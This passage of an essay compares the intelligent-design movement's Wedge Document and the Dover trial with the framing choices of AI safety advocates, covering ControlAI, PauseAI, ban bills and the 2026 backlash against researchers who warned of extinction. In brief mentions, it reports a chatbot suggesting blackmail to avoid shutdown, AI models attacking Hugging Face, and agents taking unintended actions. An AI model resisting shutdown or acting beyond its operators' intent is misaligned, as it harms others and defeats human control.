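Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things are too intricate to have arisen without an intelligent cause. Its supporters present it as science. The biochemist Michael Behe, for example, argues that cells contain tiny machines that would not work if any part were missing, so they could not have evolved bit by bit. The movement does not publicly say who the designer was.

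The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, set up a center to promote such ideas in 1996. In 1999 a mail clerk in the city received one of the center's papers to copy. According to the National Center for Science Education's *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document*, the packet was marked "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION" and had Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* on the cover. It soon appeared on the internet, where people called it the Wedge Document.

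In the Wedge Document, the Discovery Institute wrote that its Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture sought "nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies". Materialism is the view that nothing exists except matter and energy, and the institute blamed it for moral relativism and a decline in personal responsibility. It wanted people to believe that God created nature and human beings. It compared materialist science to a giant tree that a small wedge can split if driven in at the weakest point.

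The plan had three phases. The center would first pay for research and publications, then publicize them to journalists, academics and congressional staff while holding seminars for Christians, its "natural constituency". Finally, it would confront its opponents at conferences, and perhaps go to court if schools resisted teaching intelligent design. The center hoped ten states would begin to include it in their science curricula within five years, and that it would be the dominant view in science within twenty.

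The goals in the Wedge Document did not contradict the public argument for intelligent design. Someone can think that cells show signs of design and also hope that this idea will lead people to God. But a person who had heard only the argument about cells would not have guessed that it was part of a plan to change law, politics and the arts.

### The Dover school board

In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of other theories, including intelligent design. It told biology teachers to read students a statement saying that evolution was "not a fact" and that they could learn about intelligent design from the book *Of Pandas and People*. Eleven parents sued. The teachers refused to read the statement, so administrators read it instead.

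The board's motive mattered because the Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. In 1987 the Supreme Court had struck down a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach "creation science" as well. Under the *Lemon* test, which the court has since abandoned, a policy was unconstitutional if it had no sincere secular purpose, or if its main effect was to advance religion. A policy failed a second test if an informed observer would think the government was endorsing religion. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, Judge Jones (2005) applied both tests and ruled against the board.

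Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, testified for the parents. She had traced the history of the wedge strategy in an essay for Internet Infidels and co-written a book about it, *Creationism's Trojan Horse*. In court she used the Wedge Document to show that the movement's goals were religious. The board's lawyers objected that the board members had never heard of it. Jones answered that the document was evidence of what intelligent design was, whether or not the board knew about it.

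The drafts of *Of Pandas and People*, which dated from before and after the 1987 ruling, were more damaging. The early drafts defined creation as life beginning abruptly "through an intelligent agency", with fish already having fins and birds already having feathers. The published book gave the same definition for intelligent design. In drafts from shortly after the ruling, "intelligent design" had systematically replaced "creation" and related words, which had appeared about 150 times. Jones thought the book's history was probably the strongest evidence that intelligent design was a form of creationism.

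Jones also found that the board's secular reasons, better science education and critical thinking, were a pretext. He based this on what its members had said and done. The superintendent's notes from a 2002 retreat listed "creationism" as one member's top issue and school prayer as his second. The board had consulted no scientists and ignored its own science teachers, and most of those who voted for the policy admitted that they didn't know precisely what intelligent design was. Some members then gave false testimony, and Jones wrote that they would "lie to cover their tracks and disguise the real purpose" behind the policy.

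The leaked plan had less effect than its fame suggests. It helped show that intelligent design was religious, but the board would probably have lost the court case even without it. People in Dover had not needed a leak to see that the policy was religious. Two local newspapers published 225 letters about it between June 2004 and September 2005, and 146 of them discussed it in religious terms.

### "So what?"

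The institute says it ignored the fuss about the document for a long time. Nearly five years after the leak, it responded with *The “Wedge Document”: “So What?”* It wrote that the document was an early fundraising proposal and that much of the text had already appeared on its website and in a brochure. Phillip Johnson, the law professor who began the movement, had published a book about his version of the strategy in 2000. The institute denied wanting a theocracy and said it still stood by the passages critics objected to.

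These are reasonable points, though they don't explain why anyone stamped the packet "TOP SECRET". The fundraising defense is also awkward. In a forum discussion, *20 Years Ago, the Intelligent Design Movement’s “Wedge Document” Was Exposed*, one of the institute's defenders said that fundraising documents rarely make modest claims. The next question was whether this meant the document contained lies. Either the institute had misled its donors by exaggerating its religious aims to please them, or the aims were real.

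The institute's better argument was that motives don't settle whether a claim is true. Judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy. The institute pointed out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had praised Darwin for making it possible to be "an intellectually fulfilled atheist". This doesn't refute evolution, so a Christian's hopes can't refute intelligent design.

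That is correct, and Jones didn't commit the fallacy. He took no position on whether intelligent design was true, and accepted that many of its leading advocates sincerely believed in it. He considered the board's motives because the law required him to determine its purpose.

He gave separate reasons for ruling that intelligent design was not science. It relied on supernatural causes, it treated any problem with evolution as evidence for design, and scientists had refuted its criticisms of evolution. Behe conceded at the trial that no peer-reviewed article supported by experiments or calculations gave a detailed account of how any biological system had been designed. The movement had failed by its own standard, since the institute had called research the essential first phase in the Wedge Document, without which the project would be "just another attempt to indoctrinate instead of persuade".

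The legislator can ignore the adviser's motives when he looks at a controlled trial of chatbots, because he can get someone else to check the trial. But when she tells him that the experts she talks to are worried, he has to rely on her choice of experts and her account of what they said, so he can sensibly ask what she wants without committing the genetic fallacy.

### The movement and public opinion afterward

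In the month before the ruling, Dover's voters replaced eight school board members who had supported intelligent design with eight candidates who opposed the policy, so there was no appeal, according to the National Center for Science Education. The decision was therefore binding only in the Middle District of Pennsylvania, although Education Week (2005) reported that legal observers expected it to influence schools and courts elsewhere.

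It seems to have done so. Fifteen years later Richard Katskee, one of the parents' lawyers, told Church & State that every attempt since then to get intelligent design into public schools had failed. In 2025 *Judge Jones Reflects on Kitzmiller v. Dover*, in the student journal Vanderbilt Political Review, called the idea "virtually extinct". *Has the Discovery Institute changed its mission* (2023), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, compared the Wedge Document's goals with its timetable and judged the plan "a miserable failure". Intelligent design has not become the dominant view in science, which the document had set as a twenty-year goal.

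The movement, however, claimed to have "flourished" as a research program in Intelligent Design the Future's *Casey Luskin* (2025), a podcast marking the trial's twentieth anniversary. A Korean summary of an article from the institute, idnews' *도버 판결 20년 지났지만 지적설계는 여전히 살아있다* (2025), lists ten states whose science standards let teachers and students analyze evolution critically. The institute had once hoped that ten states would teach intelligent design, so this is a much smaller success.

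The movement also had limited control over the case that harmed it so much. The board took legal advice from the institute, but the Thomas More Law Center defended it in court. William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design and academic editor at the publisher of *Of Pandas and People*, was for a time an expert witness. He writes in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Twenty Years On* that the law center dropped him after refusing to let him have his own attorney at his deposition. People who make an argument can suffer for what their allies do with it, and the movement's allies in Dover barely understood its argument.

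Polls show no sudden change in Americans' belief in creationism. Gallup has asked since 1982 whether God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. The share who said so was 44% in 1982 and, according to The Washington Times (2024), peaked at 47% in 1999, the year of the leak. It was still 46% in 2012, seven years after the ruling, as TheBlaze's *Nearly Half of Americans Believe in Creationism Over Evolution* (2012) reported. It fell to 42% in 2014, which Gallup's *In U.S., 42% Believe Creationist View of Human Origins* described as little change over three decades. By 2024 it was 37%, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism at a new low, according to Gallup*. A Gallup consultant linked the long decline to Americans becoming less religious. In July 2026 Research Co. (2026), which words its question differently, found that 29% definitely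 believed this and 10% thought it probable.

If the leak or the trial had changed many minds, the 2012 figure should have been lower. This resembles the front-group experiment, in which exposing a group hurt its credibility but barely changed opinion on the issue. The polls are a poor test of that pattern, though, because they measured belief in creationism, and someone who accepts intelligent design could also choose Gallup's answer that human beings evolved with God's guidance. None of them measured trust in the Discovery Institute, so they can't show how much trust it lost.

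### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Nobody seems to have compared AI safety with the Wedge Document in print, so the comparison here is only an analogy. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* comes closest, arguing that effective altruism was devoted to AI risk from the beginning, while outsiders thought it was a movement against global poverty. It accuses the movement of using charity to hide its focus on AI, whereas the adviser hid a fear of extinction by talking about bioweapons.

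Like the Discovery Institute, she made a narrower case in public than the one she cared about most. If a newspaper obtained a memo in which she planned this, her opponents could reinterpret everything she had ever said as part of the plan, including remarks she had meant straightforwardly, and they might keep doing so for years. The Wedge Document had been online for more than six years when Jones quoted it, and a month before his ruling Religion News Service was still covering it, in *Discovery Institute’s ‘Wedge’ Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005). The institute complained about its critics' obsession with "our sources of funding, our motivations, and our allegedly sinister plans", a complaint that Horizon or RAND could also have made in 2023.

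Even the edited textbook has a mild parallel, because Open Philanthropy dropped the word "longtermist" from its fellowship's criteria. But both versions of the criteria were public, and no court had just ruled against the first one.

The legal difference is larger. A religious purpose made Dover's policy unconstitutional, so the board's real reason counted against the policy however good its stated reasons were. Nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from regulating AI out of fear of extinction. If the legislator discovers that the adviser has this fear and finds it reasonable, he has another reason to support the adviser's bill.

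The evidence differs too. At the trial, the expert for intelligent design could not point to any research of the kind it needed. The claim that AI helps people make bioweapons was also poorly supported at first, but researchers could test it, and some of the people who had raised the alarm helped do so. Jones inferred a pretext partly because the board had not taken the steps a sincere board would have taken, such as consulting scientists. The biosecurity researchers do much better by that standard.

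AI safety advocates had also stated their larger fear publicly. Lajoie and Sridhar, two AI researchers in Montreal, wrote of a "frenzy of concern" around the time of the 2023 statement on extinction. The Discovery Institute could say that its website had mentioned its religious aims, but it never campaigned to bring them to the world's attention. Jeff Alstott's email from RAND is the closest thing to a leaked plan in the AI case, and it revealed no secret belief.

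The intelligent design case can't show that moderated framing does more harm than candor. After the Supreme Court's 1987 decision, a school board that openly wanted to teach creationism as science was bound to lose. Candor would therefore have meant immediate defeat for the movement in public schools, while concealment at least postponed it. The adviser, by contrast, could have told the legislator what she feared most and still asked him for the same bill.

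## What openly existential-risk campaigns gained and lost

Intelligent design's supporters could not have won if they had been candid, so the adviser will learn more from groups that talked about extinction from their first meeting. If candor does as much harm as she feared, most politicians should have politely turned these groups down and few should have supported them. Individual politicians have been more receptive than that, though none of the bans the groups want has become law.

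### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, the nonprofit whose meetings with British lawmakers Gabriel Alfour described, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In December 2024, about three of its staff began contacting politicians they had never met. They offered each a briefing on extinction risk, then asked for public support. Andrea Miotti, its founder, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words".

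According to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed its statement. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

Dividing 125 by 160 gives a success rate of 78%, which is too high because some people signed without a meeting. Among politicians who met ControlAI and had not supported it before, about 48.5% signed. This rate excludes everyone who ignored the invitation, and those who agree to hear about extinction are probably more open to the idea than the adviser's legislator was. The rate is still far higher than she would have guessed.

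Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post, and they want donors to give ControlAI more money. They disclose the connection at the top. They rank ControlAI's recruiting among the fastest of nine British campaigns, but another of the nine suggests that signatures achieve little by themselves. Friends of the Earth got 412 members of Parliament to sign a motion on climate change and won a binding climate law within three and a half years, but it also had well over a hundred staff.

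The statement that politicians signed was milder than what ControlAI told them. It cites Nobel Prize winners, scientists and AI executives who have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could sign this without personally predicting that AI might kill everyone or supporting a ban. ControlAI raised the ban later, focusing more directly on prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, according to its *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026).

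Some of them then spoke bluntly in public. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged the government to "publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). In March the Labour politician Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other members of Parliament co-sponsored it.

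On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

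The government refused, saying a ban was not the "right approach", but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law prevents companies from training the most advanced models there. A technology lawyer says in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the law. The bill was unlikely to pass anyway, since bills from ordinary members rarely do without government support.

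The bill is also about security. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security by making human authorities ineffective. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes Sobel telling Parliament that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". So even a group known for speaking openly about extinction used more familiar language when it wanted a law. Unlike the adviser, though, ControlAI had already told these politicians what it feared most. Des Browne, a former defense secretary who supports the campaign, made both arguments together, writing that superintelligence could strip every state of its sovereignty and also "extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026).

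### A statement, a book and a bill in Congress

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Signing it meant endorsing much more than the 2023 statement on extinction, which had proposed no policy. One signatory wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that AI experts, policymakers and public figures had signed, and that the ban should be international and last "for the foreseeable future". A year later, Breese reported that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence.

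*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a month before the statement and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Nate Soares went on tour with it, and in February 2026 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill would introduce prison terms of up to 20 years and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

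Sanders's bill is close to the most Soares and Yudkowsky could have asked for, but they may deserve only a little of the credit. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". It also cites the frightening news about AI that appears almost daily.

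The bill's prospects were poor too. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that people following the issue saw only one AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were still drafting it. But Gold also reported that Jacob Coxon had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention when he resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said bluntly that people building AI believe it "could kill us all". If so, candor about extinction helped a more moderate bill, which is roughly what Connor Leahy and Alfour would have predicted.

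### PauseAI's marches

On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI, which organized the march with Pull the Plug and other groups, called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI (PauseAI, 2026). The next month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer described them as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white".

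The London marchers' demand was modest for people who think humanity is in danger. They wanted the head of every AI company to publicly support a pause, on condition that all the others paused too and independent auditors verified it. An executive who expects a rival to refuse can agree to this without expecting to have to pause. According to PauseAI's *March Against the Machines*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already expressed such support.

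In September 2026 Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. Within seven months, PauseAI had seen industry leaders endorse something close to its demand, though there was no pause. The 300 marchers probably deserve little of the credit, because the Hugging Face incident and the letter from AI companies' employees had come in the meantime.

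The turnout is also an imperfect measure of the appeal of extinction warnings. One of PauseAI's speakers talked about autonomous weapons, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that the call to attend had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy.

PauseAI also had some influence inside Parliament. When a member opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025, he thanked two people from PauseAI by name for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Because he did this publicly, anyone who thought PauseAI had too much influence over the debate could say so that same afternoon. Jeff Alstott, by contrast, had asked readers of his licensing plan to keep his name off the public internet.

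### What quieter advocacy obtained

Advocates who made more modest demands gained more in laws and institutions. They got Biden's reporting rules (until Trump rescinded them), California's SB 53 and what is now Britain's AI Security Institute.

The institute has turned out to matter for extinction risk as well. On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what he wanted other countries to agree on, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts. He did not propose a ban. The government had also set aside another £500 million for testing models and cyber defenses.

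In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said this had come from the institute, the leading AI companies and other heads of government. He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The prime minister listened to a version of ControlAI's warning when it came from a body that spends much of its time on familiar dangers.

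ControlAI may have made him more willing to listen. It says it has briefed the prime minister's office, and its supporters had asked for AI to be on the G20 agenda. Moderates also cannot take all the credit for the institute, since Rishi Sunak's government set it up in the months after hundreds of experts had publicly warned of extinction from AI.

The two kinds of advocacy differed in too many other ways for their results to show how much candor hurts a campaign. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents, while Sobel's bill would send people to prison. A ban would be harder to pass than a reporting rule even if its supporters never mentioned extinction. The American moderates also had far more money and, as RAND's part in the executive order shows, better access to government. ControlAI had three people talking mostly to politicians outside the government.

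A fair test would need two similar groups to ask for the same law at the same time, with only one mentioning extinction. ControlAI did at least make the same argument while asking for different things, so its record helps separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the request. By May 2026, 93 members of the Westminster Parliament had signed its mild statement, and in September more than 70 signed the letter supporting a ban. If the signatories were mostly the same people, asking for a ban lost ControlAI only about a quarter of its support.

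But a lot had happened over the summer, and some politicians who signed in September might have refused in May. Developments in AI were already making politicians more receptive to advocates of every kind. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators had not intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Burnham said that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

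### Ridicule, closed doors and the attack on Altman's home

The open campaigns' candor drew insults and skepticism. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump call them "doomers". Hank Green, a popular science broadcaster who has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

ControlAI has also had little contact with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This is weak evidence that talk of extinction made ministers less willing to meet the group, because ControlAI concentrated on other politicians and any small nonprofit would struggle to compete with Google for a minister's time.

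A more serious setback came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Posts from a newsletter account in his name had discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but Chris Lehane, by then OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

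Anyone can post on a public server, so the messages don't make PauseAI responsible. Transformer also pointed out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. Still, someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone has a motive for violence that a briefing on DNA synthesis would not give them. The adviser avoided being associated with violence by being cautious.

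The risk has made some groups careful about their spokespeople. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he said on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that a reasonable public would want to shut AI down.

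### Paid videos

ControlAI has reached far more people through other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

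The Frame Fellowship supports experienced video creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish has to be about AI's effects on society. That can mean job losses as well as catastrophe. Its recruits have included former climate campaigners and someone who used to make videos about novels.

Campaigners who pay for attention invite the charge that money is creating the fear. The investor Marc Andreessen has called such efforts "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money". Green is a partial counterexample, because he took ControlAI's sponsorship and still says publicly that he doubts its central claim. He also did unsponsored interviews with critics of the industry's hype. But his case also shows that a sponsor can reach nearly two million people through a trusted broadcaster it hasn't convinced.

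Campaigners who are open about their fears don't always present the evidence carefully. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told an audience at a Frame event that one of his videos flopped until he changed its title. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views.

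These groups have been less consistently open about money than about their beliefs. The Future of Life Institute publishes its video budget on its application form, and ControlAI discussed its sponsorships with the *Inquirer*. But when the newspaper asked two of the movement's most important donors for comment, Coefficient Giving declined and Jaan Tallinn did not reply. And when a video names its sponsor, viewers learn who paid the creator but not who funded the sponsor.

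Some of Frame's fellows make videos mainly about work and jobs, for viewers who may never have heard of AI safety. A viewer who later learns that the video came from a program run by people worried about extinction could feel much as the legislator did, even though the program never hid that worry. The fellow could prevent this by mentioning the fellowship at the start of the video.

Candor has not protected these groups from the hidden-agenda charge either. The same political committees that call them doomers accuse them of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic, even though the groups want to ban what Anthropic is trying to build and have protested outside its office.

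## The attacks of autumn 2026 on people who had spoken openly

In September 2026 a researcher leaving Anthropic told more than 100 million people that AI might soon kill everyone. Within a week, critics were claiming that his warning served a hidden agenda. They couldn't accuse him of hiding his fear, so they asked who had once given him a scholarship, which groups he had belonged to and why he had resigned when he did.

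The adviser could take this as proof that candor would have gained her nothing, since critics would have accused her of something anyway. In the comparison of moderated framing with candor, *A* is the trust that even a candid speaker should expect to lose to hidden-agenda charges. Autumn 2026 is the best opportunity so far to see how large *A* might be outside an experiment.

### From the July letter to the Pentagon's post

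On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing its advance.

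The letter did not mention extinction, but some signatories came close to doing so in personal comments published with it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to survive.

Jacob Coxon was blunter. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported his accusation that both companies were racing toward superintelligence and his insistence that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". The people building AI, he wrote, earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). By September 25 his posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston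 (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

Others had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. He thinks the public was more receptive to Coxon because it had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

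The replies from Coxon's former colleagues are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), but he planned to keep building. On September 12 he published his essay on pacing AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, and it soon led to the antitrust lawsuit.

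The administration replied on Monday, September 14. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared it to his own impeachments. Scribner reported that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The White House reposted the slogan. Scribner also reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". In a memo quoted by eNCA, the White House mocked effective altruists' interest in animal welfare, saying they preferred saving "shrimp over families".

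Forlini describes these attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. The administration feared that a slowdown would help China and bring down a stock market that AI companies had been holding up. The officials who accused others of a hidden agenda therefore had a strong interest of their own in preventing legislation.

### What the critics found

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military. The same Monday, in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, he called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He wrote that its money runs through both the institutions building AI and those seeking to govern it, and that its followers are a "Leninist vanguard" who want to decide the future for everyone else. According to Kanchwala's *'Attempted Coup'* (2026), he opened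 with Coxon and cited Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest. Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud, had promised his fortune to the movement's causes.

Sankar is right that some of the same money has reached both Anthropic and its critics. Calling the money "unseen" is harder to defend, because newspapers had been writing about it for three years. His account could also be true without anyone lying. In October he said that AI researchers were taking up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer, and called this "mass psychosis" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*). Researchers who did this would presumably believe what they say about how powerful AI will become.

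Questions about Coxon himself began within two days, when the conservative site Townhall ran Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. The fullest answer came in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* by Ben Goertzel (2026), who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. The next year, Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry and then chosen his moment to leave, rather than someone who had become frightened by his work.

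Goertzel acknowledges the limits of his case. He calls the scholarship figure "online gossip" because he could no longer find public records naming the recipients. He says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. Those shares were presumably worth far more than the scholarship, so money is a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation.

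Goertzel's best point is that Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence of what is inside an AI company if he was already afraid when he went in. Readers who hear that an engineer came out terrified will assume that he saw something terrifying. A sentence about the fellowship and the scholarship would have let them allow for his earlier fear, and would have left Goertzel with little to reveal. But Coxon's most striking claim was about what other people in the industry believe. Three of Anthropic's safety researchers supported his account, and their support doesn't depend on who paid for his studies in 2022.

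In October the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, applied the same method to the July letter. Wang reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organizational support. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. The other, Steven Adler, had donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through a nonprofit. Wang also stressed the timing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and the letter followed on July 28. Lieu had taken donations from Anthropic. So had Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced a revised FRONTIER Act the same day as Lieu's bill.

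Wang calls this effort "premeditated". Some of it may have been, since a letter with more than a thousand signatures is hard to organize in a week. But a fire-safety group may keep a bill ready to publish after the next big fire, and nobody would conclude from this that it doesn't care about fires. Most of the connections also came from public sources, including donation records and Encode's own list of funders. Anthropic's involvement was public too, because its chief executive had signed the letter. The donations to Obernolte are weak evidence that Anthropic was buying the FRONTIER Act, because the company had been promoting its own, milder framework since June.

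The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, saw a different agenda. Its article *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that people who used to police speech on social media are moving into AI safety. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to banning Trump from Facebook or fully restoring his account, such as delaying his posts by seven days. Two years later OpenAI put him on a committee for a program on public participation in setting AI rules. This shows that one man worked on both subjects. The article also complains that the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has supported open borders, which has no obvious bearing on the quality of METR's tests.

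The foundation makes a better argument about conflicts of interest. AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups interpret the alarming results, and donors pay for journalists to cover them. The public then demands more testing, often by the same groups. Even if everyone in this cycle were sincere, organizations like METR would gain influence from a law requiring outside evaluators, so legislators should be careful about letting them write it.

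Some critics with no evident interest in selling AI also thought the movement had more to explain. Duncan, a software engineer, wrote about abusive experiments and other scandals in the community where many of these fears developed, and argued that this history matters when people from it ask for public trust. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complained that people treat the AI industry's grand predictions as settled fact while the odder beliefs behind them are "brushed under the rug". Coxon had been candid about extinction, but a critic looking for something to expose can still turn to a person's friends, philosophy or views on other subjects, such as shrimp.

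### Tracing the critics in return

Tyler Johnston then scrutinized Coxon's critics in the way they had scrutinized Coxon. He writes for Model Republic, the publication that had compared the look-alike posts about the AI OVERWATCH Act. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were attacking AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been in use for a long time, but they spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

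Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House or the industry. These included the accounts of the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work, and the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. He concluded that the accusation of a well-funded influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

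He also reported evidence against a simple version of this theory. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as corporate hype.

The spike is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. If Coxon's critics and defenders both posted ten times as often after September 8, the increase would show only that he was in the news. Johnston searched for attacks and looked up who had made them, so his count can't show whether Coxon's defenders also posted more. The rare typing error that two accounts both made in January was better evidence of a common script.

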